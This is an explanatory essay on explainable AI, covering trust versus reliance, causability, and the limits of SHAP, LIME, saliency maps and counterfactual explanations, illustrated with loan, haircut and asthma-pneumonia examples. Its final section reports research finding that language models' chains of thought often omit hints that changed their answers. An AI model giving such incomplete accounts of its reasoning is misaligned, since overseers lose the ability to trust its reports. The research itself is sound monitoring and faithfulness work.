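# Do AI Explanations Increase Trust, and Do They Help People Understand Cause and Effect?

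## Explanations, trust and reliance: what the terms mean and how they are measured

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. A neural network turns its inputs into a recommendation using millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can simply read the reason for the recommendation from those weights. XAI methods therefore supply a reason separately, and the user sees it beside the recommendation.

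A loan officer at a bank is a typical user. Suppose an applicant with an income of $38,000 asks for a loan. The bank's AI system estimates a 24% risk of default and recommends refusal, but the officer makes the final decision. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to give applicants reasons when they refuse a loan, according to the review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020).

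### Forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. For this applicant, it might start from the average default risk of 10% and add the contributions of existing debt (+9 points), two late payments (+6), income (+3) and ten years with one employer (−4), for a total of 24%. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the main methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the system's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model approximates the system only for applications similar to this one, and its weights become the explanation. SHAP, another common method, divides the difference between this output and the average output among the inputs, so the contributions add up as in the example above.

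A saliency map is a feature attribution for images, shown as a heatmap. If the bank's system also reads a scan of the applicant's payslip, the map might color the net pay line bright red. Some methods produce the map by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how much the output changes.

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output: "If existing debt had been $4,000 lower, the system would have recommended approval." In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using such statements to help people understand an automated decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

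A written rationale is an explanation in ordinary prose, now usually written by a language model. A rationale for refusing a loan might read, "The applicant already carries a lot of debt for this income and has recently missed two payments, so a further loan would be risky." Of these types of explanation, it is the easiest to read but the least closely tied to the calculation behind the decision, because a language model can write a plausible paragraph about a refusal regardless of what caused it.

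### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that the system will serve them well when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behavior, measured by how often the user follows the system's advice. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that later researchers often cite for its definition of trust, John Lee and Katrina See argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely.

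But how much people trust a system can easily differ from how much they rely on it. An officer with forty files to clear by evening may follow a system she distrusts, and one who trusts the system may still override it because he knows the applicant's employer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. Earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also suggests that people may accept advice from a system they have reservations about.

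In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire scores for their inclination to rely on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = .425). The scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. They correlated more weakly with how often participants used the system's explanations in their decisions (r = .26).

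Reliance can be good or bad. Someone who accepts every recommendation relies fully on the system but exercises no judgment. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and overreliance means following advice that is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo et al., 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation. It separately calculates the loss from following recommendations too often or too seldom and the loss from failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

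### How researchers measure them

Researchers usually measure trust with a rating scale. For instance, in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their trust, their understanding and the clarity of the information from 1 to 5. Such ratings record an impression, and a user may rate a system highly merely because it tends to agree with them.

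Measuring reliance requires a record of users' decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two common measures, each used in eight of them. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which the user changed to the system's answer, out of those in which the user's first answer differed from it. When the advice is a number, such as a sum to lend, researchers can measure how far the user moved toward it. For example, a loan officer who first thinks of $10,000, sees a recommendation of $14,000 and settles on $12,000 has moved halfway.

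Agreeing with a system's advice does not by itself show reliance. An officer who would have refused the applicant anyway agrees with the system without relying on it, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) treats reliance as unknowable when the user's first answer matched the advice. To address this, 20 of the 22 experiments had people answer alone, see the advice, and then answer again. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may cling to their first answer under this procedure, and that in many real decisions people see the advice from the start, so they never form an independent first answer.

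None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was right. In a two-step experiment with yes-or-no answers, researchers can use that information to measure appropriate reliance in two situations. If the officer was wrong at first and the system was right, the officer should switch. The share of such cases in which people switch is their relative AI reliance. If the officer was right at first and the system was wrong, the officer should keep the first answer. The share of such cases in which people do so is their relative self-reliance.

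Researchers still define over-reliance differently, so two teams could report different rates of it from the same decisions. Suppose the officer and the system both wrongly favor refusal, and the officer refuses. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, this is over-reliance because the final decision follows wrong advice. It doesn't count under the newer view, which considers only cases where the person and the system initially disagree.

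### How reliance can rise while accuracy does not

Cohen and colleagues use a pair of measures that is particularly useful for judging explanations. The agreement rate is the share of correct AI answers that the user accepts. The recovery rate is the share of wrong AI answers that the user replaces with the right answer. (In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong answer is enough; with five options, the user must also find the right one.)

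These two rates and the system's own accuracy fix the accuracy of the final decisions. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the agreement rate and r the recovery rate. In a fraction p of cases the advice is right, and the user ends up right by accepting it, which happens at rate a. In the remaining 1 − p the advice is wrong, and the user ends up right only by recovering, at rate r. So

$$\text{accuracy} = p \cdot a + (1-p) \cdot r$$

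Schoeffer and colleagues write the same relation as a sum of correct adherence and correct overriding. Data from an experiment by Cohen and colleagues fit it. Participants answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with the help of an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw its answers without any explanation accepted 62.5% of the correct ones and answered correctly on 27.5% of the questions it got wrong. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.275 = 0.485, which matches their measured accuracy of 48.5% and is lower than the 60% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

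Suppose the bank's system is right 70% of the time, and the bank tests it on 1,000 past applications with known outcomes. Without explanations, officers have an agreement rate of 80% and a recovery rate of 50%. With explanations, agreement rises to 90% and recovery falls to 25%. The officers' accuracy falls from 71% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5) to 70.5% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.25).

| Per 1,000 applications | Without explanations | With explanations |
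|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 700) | 560 | 630 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected (of 300) | 150 | 75 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 300) | 150 | 225 |
| All recommendations followed | 710 | 855 |
| Correct final decisions | 710 | 705 |

The officers follow the system in 85.5% of cases instead of 71%, and get five more decisions wrong. Researchers would see a large effect if they measured only agreement but almost none if they measured only accuracy, which would also miss that overreliance had grown by half.

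The effect on the officers' accuracy depends heavily on p, the share of cases the system gets right. At p = 0.70, each point gained in agreement adds 0.7 points of accuracy, and each point lost in recovery subtracts 0.3. If the system were right 95% of the time, the same shift in the officers' behavior would raise their accuracy from 78.5% to about 86.8%.

Accuracy can also mislead by rising when nobody's judgment has improved. An officer who cannot tell the 70% system's right recommendations from its wrong ones, and follows a random half of them, will be right half the time. If an explanation persuades her to follow 90%, again at random, her expected accuracy rises to 66%. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that such a user's expected accuracy can never exceed the system's, however much she follows it. They also construct a case in which two explanations both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%,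 one by cutting the share of advice followed from 50% to 30% and the other by raising it to 90%.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The overall gain is therefore not evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

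### What a user might understand

Explanations may also aim to help users understand, and it matters what they are meant to understand. The feature attribution for the loan gave ten years with one employer a contribution of −4 points. The officer can learn from this at least part of why the system gave its output, namely that the long employment lowered the estimated risk. This is true only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the system reached its output.

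The officer may be unable to tell from a single attribution how the system would behave on other inputs. For example, the officer may not know whether two years in the job would also have lowered the estimate, or whether ten years would still help an applicant with twice the debt.

How a system calculates its predictions is a separate question from what causes what in the world. People with steady jobs may repay their loans more often because having a job leads them to repay, or only because people with orderly finances tend both to keep their jobs and to repay. The system can use this pattern to predict repayment in either case, and a faithful explanation of its calculation would be the same in both.

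Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose defining understanding by what a person can do, which makes it testable. Predicting a system's output for a new case shows one kind of understanding, and working out which input to change to get a desired output shows another. Their running example is software that ranks job applicants. An experienced careers consultant may correctly predict that a client will rank high without knowing how the software turns an application into a rank. An applicant who knows which details affect the rank can tailor her application to move up the list, even if she doesn't know what makes a good employee.

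Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that "explanation" in XAI generally concerns "how a model works, not how the world works". Causability is the extent to which an explanation gives a particular person causal understanding in a particular context of use.

### The original hope, and the trouble with "more trust"

The early developers of these methods wanted users to trust selectively. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people decide whether to trust a prediction, choose between models, improve a poor classifier, and identify why a classifier should not be trusted. The US defense research agency DARPA, which started a large program on explainable AI in 2016, had a similar aim. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, Gunning and Aha describe systems that end users can understand and "appropriately" trust.

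Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, collect claims that explainability will "engender", "increase" or "build" trust, made with little attention to whether the system deserves it. They draw on an account in which trust is warranted only if the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test for this by giving some people a more reliable system and others a less reliable one, then checking whether people trust the more reliable system more. If an explanation raises trust equally in both, the increase is not warranted by this standard.

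Ferrario and Loi understand trust as a readiness to rely on something with little or no monitoring, so increasing trust is a poor goal when the system makes mistakes. In the invented example, 300 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and only an officer who keeps checking will catch any of them. Similarly, when a doctor uses a diagnostic AI, the patient's confidence in the two together depends on the doctor not trusting the AI completely. Explanations can also lower trust by alerting users to a system's limitations. Afroogh and colleagues point out that this is a failure if the explanations were meant to increase trust, but a success if they were meant to help people know when to withhold it.

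## What causability means, and why a true explanation can say nothing about causes

The term causability comes from medical AI. In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) argued that doctors need more than a view of a system's workings. They define explainability technically, as highlighting the parts of the input and of the model that contributed to a prediction, or to the model's accuracy on its training data, without reference to how a human thinks about the subject. They define causability as the extent to which an explanation brings an expert to a set level of causal understanding effectively, efficiently and to the expert's satisfaction in a given setting.

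The second half of that definition follows the way designers think about usability. A designer can't judge from a ticket machine's wiring whether it is usable, and has to watch particular people buy tickets and note whether they succeed, how long they take and how they feel about it. Holzinger and colleagues want researchers to test explanations similarly, by checking whether an explanation is detailed enough, how much time and effort it takes, and how satisfied the expert is with it for making the decision. They called for a scale to measure this, and a questionnaire named the System Causability Scale followed.

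Their example is a liver biopsy. An experienced pathologist had diagnosed steatohepatitis, a fatty and inflamed liver, with mild scarring in a pattern that suggested alcohol was the cause. Asked to explain the diagnosis, he listed about a dozen observations. Fat affected roughly 30% of the tissue. Some liver cells were swollen and contained Mallory-Denk bodies, which are clumps of damaged protein, and white blood cells surrounded most of these cells. He also described his general procedure, a long checklist that begins with the type and size of the specimen and ends with any foreign tissue, such as a tumor. According to Holzinger and colleagues, all these features contribute to a diagnosis, some more than others, and the pathologist connects them through a causal model of liver disease that he learned through training and experience.

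A heatmap of the same slide might color the swollen cells red. The pathologist would recognize the cells and think of alcohol, but the patient would see a red patch. Holzinger and colleagues therefore claim that researchers can measure the causability of a machine's explanation only if the explanation rests on a causal model, which most machine-learning algorithms lack, or if somebody defines a mapping between the machine's model and a human one. In *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, Holzinger (2021) compares this mapping to finding similar areas on two completely different maps. He adds that understanding also depends on what the person already knows and expects.

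With a mapping of this kind, the expert has names for what the system detected but still has to supply the causal knowledge. Even the pathologist's own list contains more reasons for the diagnosis than causes of the disease. The swollen cells, for example, are evidence of steatohepatitis and a result of it.

### Whose property, and which causes?

The abstract of the 2019 paper calls causability a property of a person and explainability a property of a system. But the body of the paper defines causability by what an explanation achieves for a person, and a few lines later proposes it as a measure of the interface between human and AI. Holzinger (2021) describes it as a property of "human intelligence". Plass, Kargl and colleagues, in *Explainability and Causability in Digital Pathology* (2023), treat a high level of causability as a high level of causal understanding by the user.

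Whether causability belongs to the person or the explanation matters when researchers measure it. Suppose a loan officer with twenty years' experience and a trainee read the same feature attribution, and only the officer correctly understands why the applicant might default. Treating causability as a property of the person would imply that the bank needs more capable staff, while treating it as a property of the explanation would give one attribution both a high and a low value. Causability makes most sense as a relation between an explanation, a reader and a context of use. A causability score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports who the readers were and what they were trying to do.

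Causability is measured partly by satisfaction, but a reader can be fully satisfied with an explanation that has misled her. Requiring "causal understanding" should rule this out, since nobody can understand a cause that doesn't exist. Checking for that understanding, however, means comparing the reader's beliefs with the real causes, and Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge that in medical diagnosis the ground truth "cannot always be well defined".

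The definition also leaves open which causes the reader should understand. Holzinger and colleagues want medical professionals to understand how and why a machine reached its decision, which concerns the causes of an output. But when they apply causal questions to medicine, they ask about causes in the world, namely whether a treatment will cure the patient and, afterwards, whether the treatment caused the recovery.

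Their claim that most machine-learning algorithms lack a causal model makes sense only for causes in the world. A program's inputs cause its output, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, and anyone who can run the program can change an input and see what happens. *Position* (Karimi, 2026), which argues that explainable AI is really a causal problem, distinguishes the causal model of the AI system from that of its surroundings. A question about a network's weights concerns the system, while the question of why most successful applicants are men concerns the world. A loan officer could fully understand what causes the bank's software to produce its outputs without understanding why people fail to repay.

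### Seeing and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the mathematics for separating causes from associations. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorts questions into three levels.

Association is about how seeing one thing changes the probability of another. For example, a shop's records may show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The shop can calculate $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of y given that we see x, directly from these records.

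Intervention concerns what happens if somebody acts, such as what sales will be if a shop doubles its price. We can't find this out just by looking up sales on days when the price was already high, because the shop may have charged more on those days for a reason, such as a shortage. Pearl writes $P(y \mid do(x))$ for the probability of y when someone sets x from outside, and he holds that no amount of passive observation alone can supply it. A randomized trial can, and so can a calculation from observed data if the analyst adds assumptions about what causes what.

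Counterfactuals are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, Joe had two years of college and earns a certain salary. What would he earn if he had finished? Even a trial doesn't answer this by itself, because nobody can rerun Joe's life with the other choice.

Most predictive models learn associations. They will use a pattern in the records whether x causes y, y causes x, something else causes both, or the pattern comes from how people selected the records. A bank that only wants to predict who will repay may not care which of these holds, but an applicant who wants to become someone who repays needs to know what causes repayment.

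### What SHAP and LIME values measure

A SHAP value measures how much an input contributes to a prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the average prediction and reveal the applicant's inputs one at a time, recording how much the expected prediction changes at each step. The size of a change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages each input's changes over all possible orders.

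The result is simple for a linear model with independent inputs. Let the prediction be a constant plus a sum of terms $\beta_j x_j$. Before input j is known, its expected contribution is $\beta_j$ times its mean. Once it is known, the contribution is $\beta_j x_j$. The other inputs make no difference to this step, so every order gives the same answer:

$$\phi_j = \beta_j \,(x_j - \text{mean of } x_j)$$

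In the loan example, ten years with one employer contributed −4 points to the estimated risk of default. Suppose the bank's model is linear and subtracts half a point for each year in the job, and the average applicant has been in their job for two years. Then the SHAP value for job tenure is −0.5 × (10 − 2) = −4.

This calculation doesn't depend on why long employment goes with repayment. The bank's software would estimate the same half point from past loans whether steady work leads people to repay or merely goes along with orderly finances. The SHAP value would be −4 in both cases, but an applicant who stayed in a job just to please the bank would benefit only in the first.

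*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the causal reading of attributions a pervasive failure and lists examples from published applied papers. One is the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution. This is false even as a description of the model. Another year in the job would change this applicant's estimate by half a point, not the four points attributed to length of employment. An applicant with exactly the average two years would get an attribution of zero for that feature, although the model uses it for everyone.

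LIME's numbers have a similar limit. Its altered copies of the application intervene on the software's inputs without changing the applicant's actual debts or job. Janzing and colleagues make this distinction explicit by using separate symbols for a person's true features and the values that enter the algorithm. They wanted to settle a technical dispute about SHAP, and they state that they are not discussing causal relations between features in the real world.

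An attribution can be wrong even about the causes of an output. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have jobs, and the bank records each applicant's job status in two identical columns. The system uses only the first column, and outputs 1 for people with jobs and 0 for the rest. For someone with a job, the output is 0.5 above average. One way of calculating SHAP fills in unknown columns with the values that usually accompany the known ones. This gives each column 0.25, although the system doesn't use the second. Janzing and colleagues prefer to fill in the unknown columns independently of the known ones, which gives 0.5 to the first column and 0 to the second. They show that this is equivalent to intervening on the system's inputs.

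So a correctly calculated SHAP value can show what caused the software's prediction without showing what causes the outcome in the world. The two can differ in either direction, as Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) found in *FADO*, using small simulated datasets whose causes they knew. One feature scored high on SHAP, but changing it would not have changed the outcome, because the outcome had caused the feature. In lending, a letter from a debt collector would be such a feature, since it is an excellent sign of default but stopping it wouldn't prevent the default. Another feature scored low despite having a large effect, because the whole effect passed through a second feature that was also an input to the predictor. Job training that helps people repay by raising their income might score low for the same reason if the system already has their income as an input.

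LIME can even highlight an input that has no statistical association with the outcome. Afroogh and colleagues describe a loan model that uses age only to remove age-related variation from other inputs. Age then looks important, though it doesn't predict default.

Physicians have many chances to make this kind of mistake, because symptoms are often the best predictors. Hattab (2026) notes in *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence* that a physician can't tell from a high SHAP value for fever whether the fever caused the condition or something else caused both.

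### A haircut that predicts a salary

Counterfactual explanations are probably the easiest to misread because they are phrased like causal claims. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested how such statements affect people's beliefs. In their scenario, a man named Tom wants a higher salary, and an AI system predicts salaries from details such as whether a person gets expensive haircuts. Adding some invented numbers to this scenario shows exactly where a true statement differs from a false belief.

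Suppose that half of all people earn a high salary. Of these, 60% buy expensive haircuts, compared with 20% of everyone else.

| Per 100 people | Buy expensive haircuts | Do not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High salary | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Lower salary | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| All | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Share with a high salary | 75% | 33% | 50% |

A good predictor whose only input is whether someone buys expensive haircuts will predict a 75% chance of a high salary for those who do and 33% for those who don't. Tom doesn't, so his prediction is 33%. The system's explanation is, "With an expensive haircut, the prediction would have been 75%." This is true of the predictor, and anyone can confirm it by changing one entry on the form.

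Now suppose that salaries cause haircuts, because people with money spend it, and that haircuts have no effect on salaries. Tom books an appointment. His salary doesn't change, so his chance of having a high one is still 33%. The prediction has risen by 42 points and is now wrong about him, because he no longer resembles the people who bought haircuts in the data.

Pearl's three levels give three different numbers in this example. Among people seen with expensive haircuts, 75% have high salaries. If someone bought expensive haircuts for the whole population, 50% would have high salaries, the same as before. If someone bought one for Tom, who we know had not bought one of his own accord, he would have a 33% chance of a high salary.

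If haircuts did cause salaries, and nothing else influenced both, the appointment would raise Tom's chance to 75%. But the table, the predictor, the counterfactual explanation and the SHAP values (−17 points for Tom and +25 for a buyer) would all be the same. So Tom could not use any explanation computed only from this predictor and this table to decide whether to book, however faithful it was.

### Asthma and pneumonia

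A hospital version of the haircut problem arose in the mid-1990s, when researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One system learned rules that people could read, including one that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying.

The rule was true of the records. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Asthmatics probably also noticed breathing trouble and sought help sooner, according to Caruana (2017) in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Without hospital care, asthmatics are at much higher risk.

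Neural networks trained on the same patients were more accurate, but the researchers decided against using them. They assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they could not tell what else might need fixing.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the data with a newer model that people can inspect in full. The data cover 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The model gives each feature its own risk score, plotted on a graph, adds scores for ten pairs of features, and sums them all. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression or random forests, two standard methods. The graphs are the model, so they are faithful to it, and no second model is needed to approximate it. The asthma graph correctly showed that the model lowered a patient's risk score for having asthma.

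Everything from the records to the explanation was accurate, but a doctor who read the graph as a fact about asthma would still have sent home some of the patients at highest risk.

Caruana (2017) argues that whether the model is right depends on how it is used. An insurer forecasting deaths under the usual care (Pearl's "seeing") should use the asthma pattern, because asthmatic patients will keep receiving that care. A hospital deciding whom to admit (Pearl's "intervening") should not, because its decision changes the care patients receive.

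This story is also a good argument for explanations, because the researchers could read the rule and ask the doctors about it. They would have missed the pattern in the opaque networks. The newer graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the old rules had not revealed. Experts could then repair the model by setting the asthma score to zero, or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raised the predicted risk.

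I think the example does show that an explanation can be useful without being causal. 

The doctors, though, had to supply the cause of the pattern the graph showed. The researchers had asked about the asthma rule because it surprised them, and they would not have questioned a misleading pattern that matched their expectations. With chest pain, Caruana and colleagues could only suspect that the patients had received earlier and more aggressive care, and they recommended further investigation before anyone edited the model.

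Even the model's makers were tempted to interpret its graphs. The predicted risk jumps slightly at age 67, and they wondered whether retirement had changed people's activity, insurance or willingness to see a doctor. They also warned that such details might come from overfitting or from correlation with other variables, and that adding or removing a feature and retraining the model would change the shape of some graphs.

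### Explanations built on causal knowledge

Several methods try to put the missing causal knowledge into the explanation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) modifies SHAP to account for how the inputs affect one another in the real world. Ordinary SHAP values of the kind Janzing and colleagues prefer can represent only direct effects. With the causal version, job training could receive credit for the income it produces. These values still explain a prediction, and someone has to supply the causal relations.

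Recourse, or advice on how to get a different decision, depends heavily on causal relations. Tešić and Hahn say that most algorithms for generating counterfactual explanations ignore the causal structure of the world. Karimi describes a calculation that uses this structure in three steps: infer what is particular to the person from the observed data, change one variable, and work out how the others change as a result.

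A hypothetical bank approves anyone whose income plus four times their savings reaches $65,000. An applicant with an income of $38,000 and savings of $5,000 has a total of $58,000. Under an ordinary counterfactual explanation, which holds savings fixed, the applicant would need to earn $7,000 more. But if people save 10% of their income plus a personal amount, which for this applicant is $1,200, a raise would also increase savings. A raise of $5,000 would then be enough, because it would bring income to $43,000 and savings to $5,500, for a total of $65,000.

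That advice depends on the assumption about saving. If the applicant spends the whole raise, the total comes to $63,000 and the bank refuses again. Recourse is also meant to change the bank's decision, which may not match the applicant's real prospects. Tom, for example, can change his predicted salary with a haircut, even if his actual salary stays the same.

Other methods aim to find what caused a particular output. They draw on the theory of actual causality, which Joseph Halpern and Pearl developed to identify the causes of single events. A simple test is to remove a factor and see whether the result changes. This test fails if an applicant has heavy debts and several missed payments, either of which alone would have led to refusal. Removing one doesn't change the refusal, so neither seems to be a cause. Halpern and Pearl's approach also considers what would happen if the remaining factors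 were different.

ReX applies this theory to image classifiers by finding the parts of an image that are sufficient to produce the classification. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, from a research hub on causality in healthcare AI, illustrates the method with brain scans. In one scan, ReX highlighted an area that largely coincided with the tumor. In another, the classifier again gave the right answer, but ReX highlighted the eyeball. The eyeball had caused the classification but not the cancer. ReX needs few assumptions about the world, because its causal claims concern only the classifier.

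Flaxman and colleagues trained a neural network, FADO, to estimate causal effects in the world directly. They used simulated datasets for which they could calculate the true effect of changing each feature. Given a new table of observations, FADO estimates those effects. On simulated data it had not seen, its estimates had a correlation with the true effects of 0.74 to 0.99, depending on the type of simulation. The lowest figure came from a type with hidden common causes. Simple correlations between each feature and the outcome tracked the true effects less closely in every type, at 0.60 to 0.86.

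The assumptions come from the simulations. If several causal stories fit a table equally well, the best such a network can do is average their effects, weighted by how common each story was in its training. For the haircut table, the effect of buying is either 0 or 42 points. A network that gave the two equal weight would output about 21, which is wrong in both cases. Some data contain clues to the direction of cause, such as distributions that are not bell-shaped, but those clues help only under further assumptions.

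Karimi goes further and argues that a correct causal model is both necessary and sufficient for answering the main questions of explainable AI. The proof of sufficiency assumes that there are no unmeasured common causes. It also defines an accurate answer as one that matches the true causal model, so the result follows largely from the definition. In practice, the model is hard to get. Afroogh and colleagues, who include Karimi, regard attributions as, at best, hints for forming hypotheses, and accept stronger claims only with evidence of causal structure that holds up in different settings.

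Data can't always provide that evidence. Pearl gives an example with three variables in which the causal assumptions have no testable consequences, so the answer depends entirely on whether they are true. An experiment would help, but testing the asthma graph this way would mean sending half of a hospital's asthmatic pneumonia patients home, and Caruana and colleagues note that randomizing patients' care is usually unethical.

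## Tests of whether explanations are true of the system

A system's output is much easier to experiment on than a patient's illness or a borrower's default. Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful to the system without asking users. They can change the system and see whether the explanation changes too, or change the input and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

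Few explanations could pass every such test. Many come from a simpler model that imitates the original. Afroogh and colleagues point out that if the imitation were perfect, the original would no longer be a black box. In practice, an explanation has to be accurate about what its reader wants to know.

### Scrambling the model

If someone destroys what a network has learned, an explanation of its output should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers layer by layer, from the output back toward the image, and redrew the saliency map after each step.

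Scrambling the network changed the map produced by the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. It also changed the map from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network to make a coarser map. But Guided Backpropagation, which calculates the gradient while discarding negative values along the way, gave almost the same map however much of the network was scrambled. So did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together.

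They also shuffled the labels of the training images, so a handwritten zero might be labeled "seven", and trained networks to memorize more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if its shape had led to the answer.

These maps look convincing because they trace outlines. Adebayo and colleagues found them strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Print on white paper has sharp edges, so such a map could highlight the figures on a loan applicant's payslip even if the bank's network had learned nothing about payslips.

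Integrated Gradients, another common method, multiplies the input by an average of gradients, so the shape of the input shows through in its maps. After the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible. A viewer would probably miss that the pattern of which pixels counted for or against the classification no longer bore any relation to the original.

The check can rule a method out, but it is easy to pass. Even a method that turned the weights into a random-looking pattern of dots would pass, because new weights would give new dots. Developers of new methods still run it, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

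### What a SHAP value can't tell its reader

An attribution can depend on the model and follow its formula exactly without answering the reader's question. For example, a loan officer may want to know whether an applicant's estimated risk would fall if the applicant earned $2,000 more. The four models in this example are invented. Each uses only income, and the bank has equal numbers of applicants at each of four incomes. Because income is the only input, its SHAP value is the applicant's estimated risk minus the average estimate.

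| Estimated risk at an income of | $36,000 | $38,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | Average | SHAP value at $38,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 14% | 13% | 12% | 1% | 10% | +3 |
| Model B | 12% | 13% | 14% | 1% | 10% | +3 |
| Model C | 13% | 13% | 13% | 1% | 10% | +3 |
| Model D | 14% | 13% | 12% | 13% | 13% | 0 |

For an applicant on $38,000, income has the same SHAP value, +3, in models A, B and C. A raise of $2,000 would lower the estimate in A, increase it in B and not change it in C. In model D, the raise would have exactly the same effect as in A, but income's SHAP value is zero because D gives a different estimate from A for people on $80,000.

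Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Suppose the officer sees +3 and has to say whether the model is A or B. If she says "A" with probability q, she is right about A with probability q and right about B with probability 1 − q. The two chances add up to 1, as they would if she had ignored the attribution and flipped a coin. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

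$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Sensitivity here is the rule's chance of detecting a behavior in a model that has it, and specificity is its chance of not reporting that behavior in a model that has the contrasting behavior. Each is the lowest such chance among the models the officer might face.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions. The method must be complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between this output and the average. It must also be linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the contribution it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions. The model must come from a class flexible enough to combine almost any behavior near the applicant with many behaviors further away, as neural networks of reasonable size can. With a linear model, attributions do reveal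 how the output responds. The data behind the average must also include cases outside the range the reader is asking about, such as the people on $80,000.

Real networks may behave better than the worst case a theorem describes. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and used attributions to judge whether raising an input would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Judgments based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

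Their alternative is to run the model again. The officer can enter $40,000 and look at the new estimate. If she doesn't know which change to try, she can try several at random. For a model whose output never changes faster than its input, their formula implies that five tries have a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in output somewhere within a 5% change in one input. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of inputs, and checking ten together takes about 20,000.

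### Hints that language models leave out

A written rationale has no formula that researchers can examine, so they usually add something to the question that could influence the answer and check whether the rationale mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added misleading features to difficult reasoning questions, such as a user's suggested answer or sample questions in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning they write before answering.

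Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Its researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers can't assume that a longer chain is more likely to disclose a hint.

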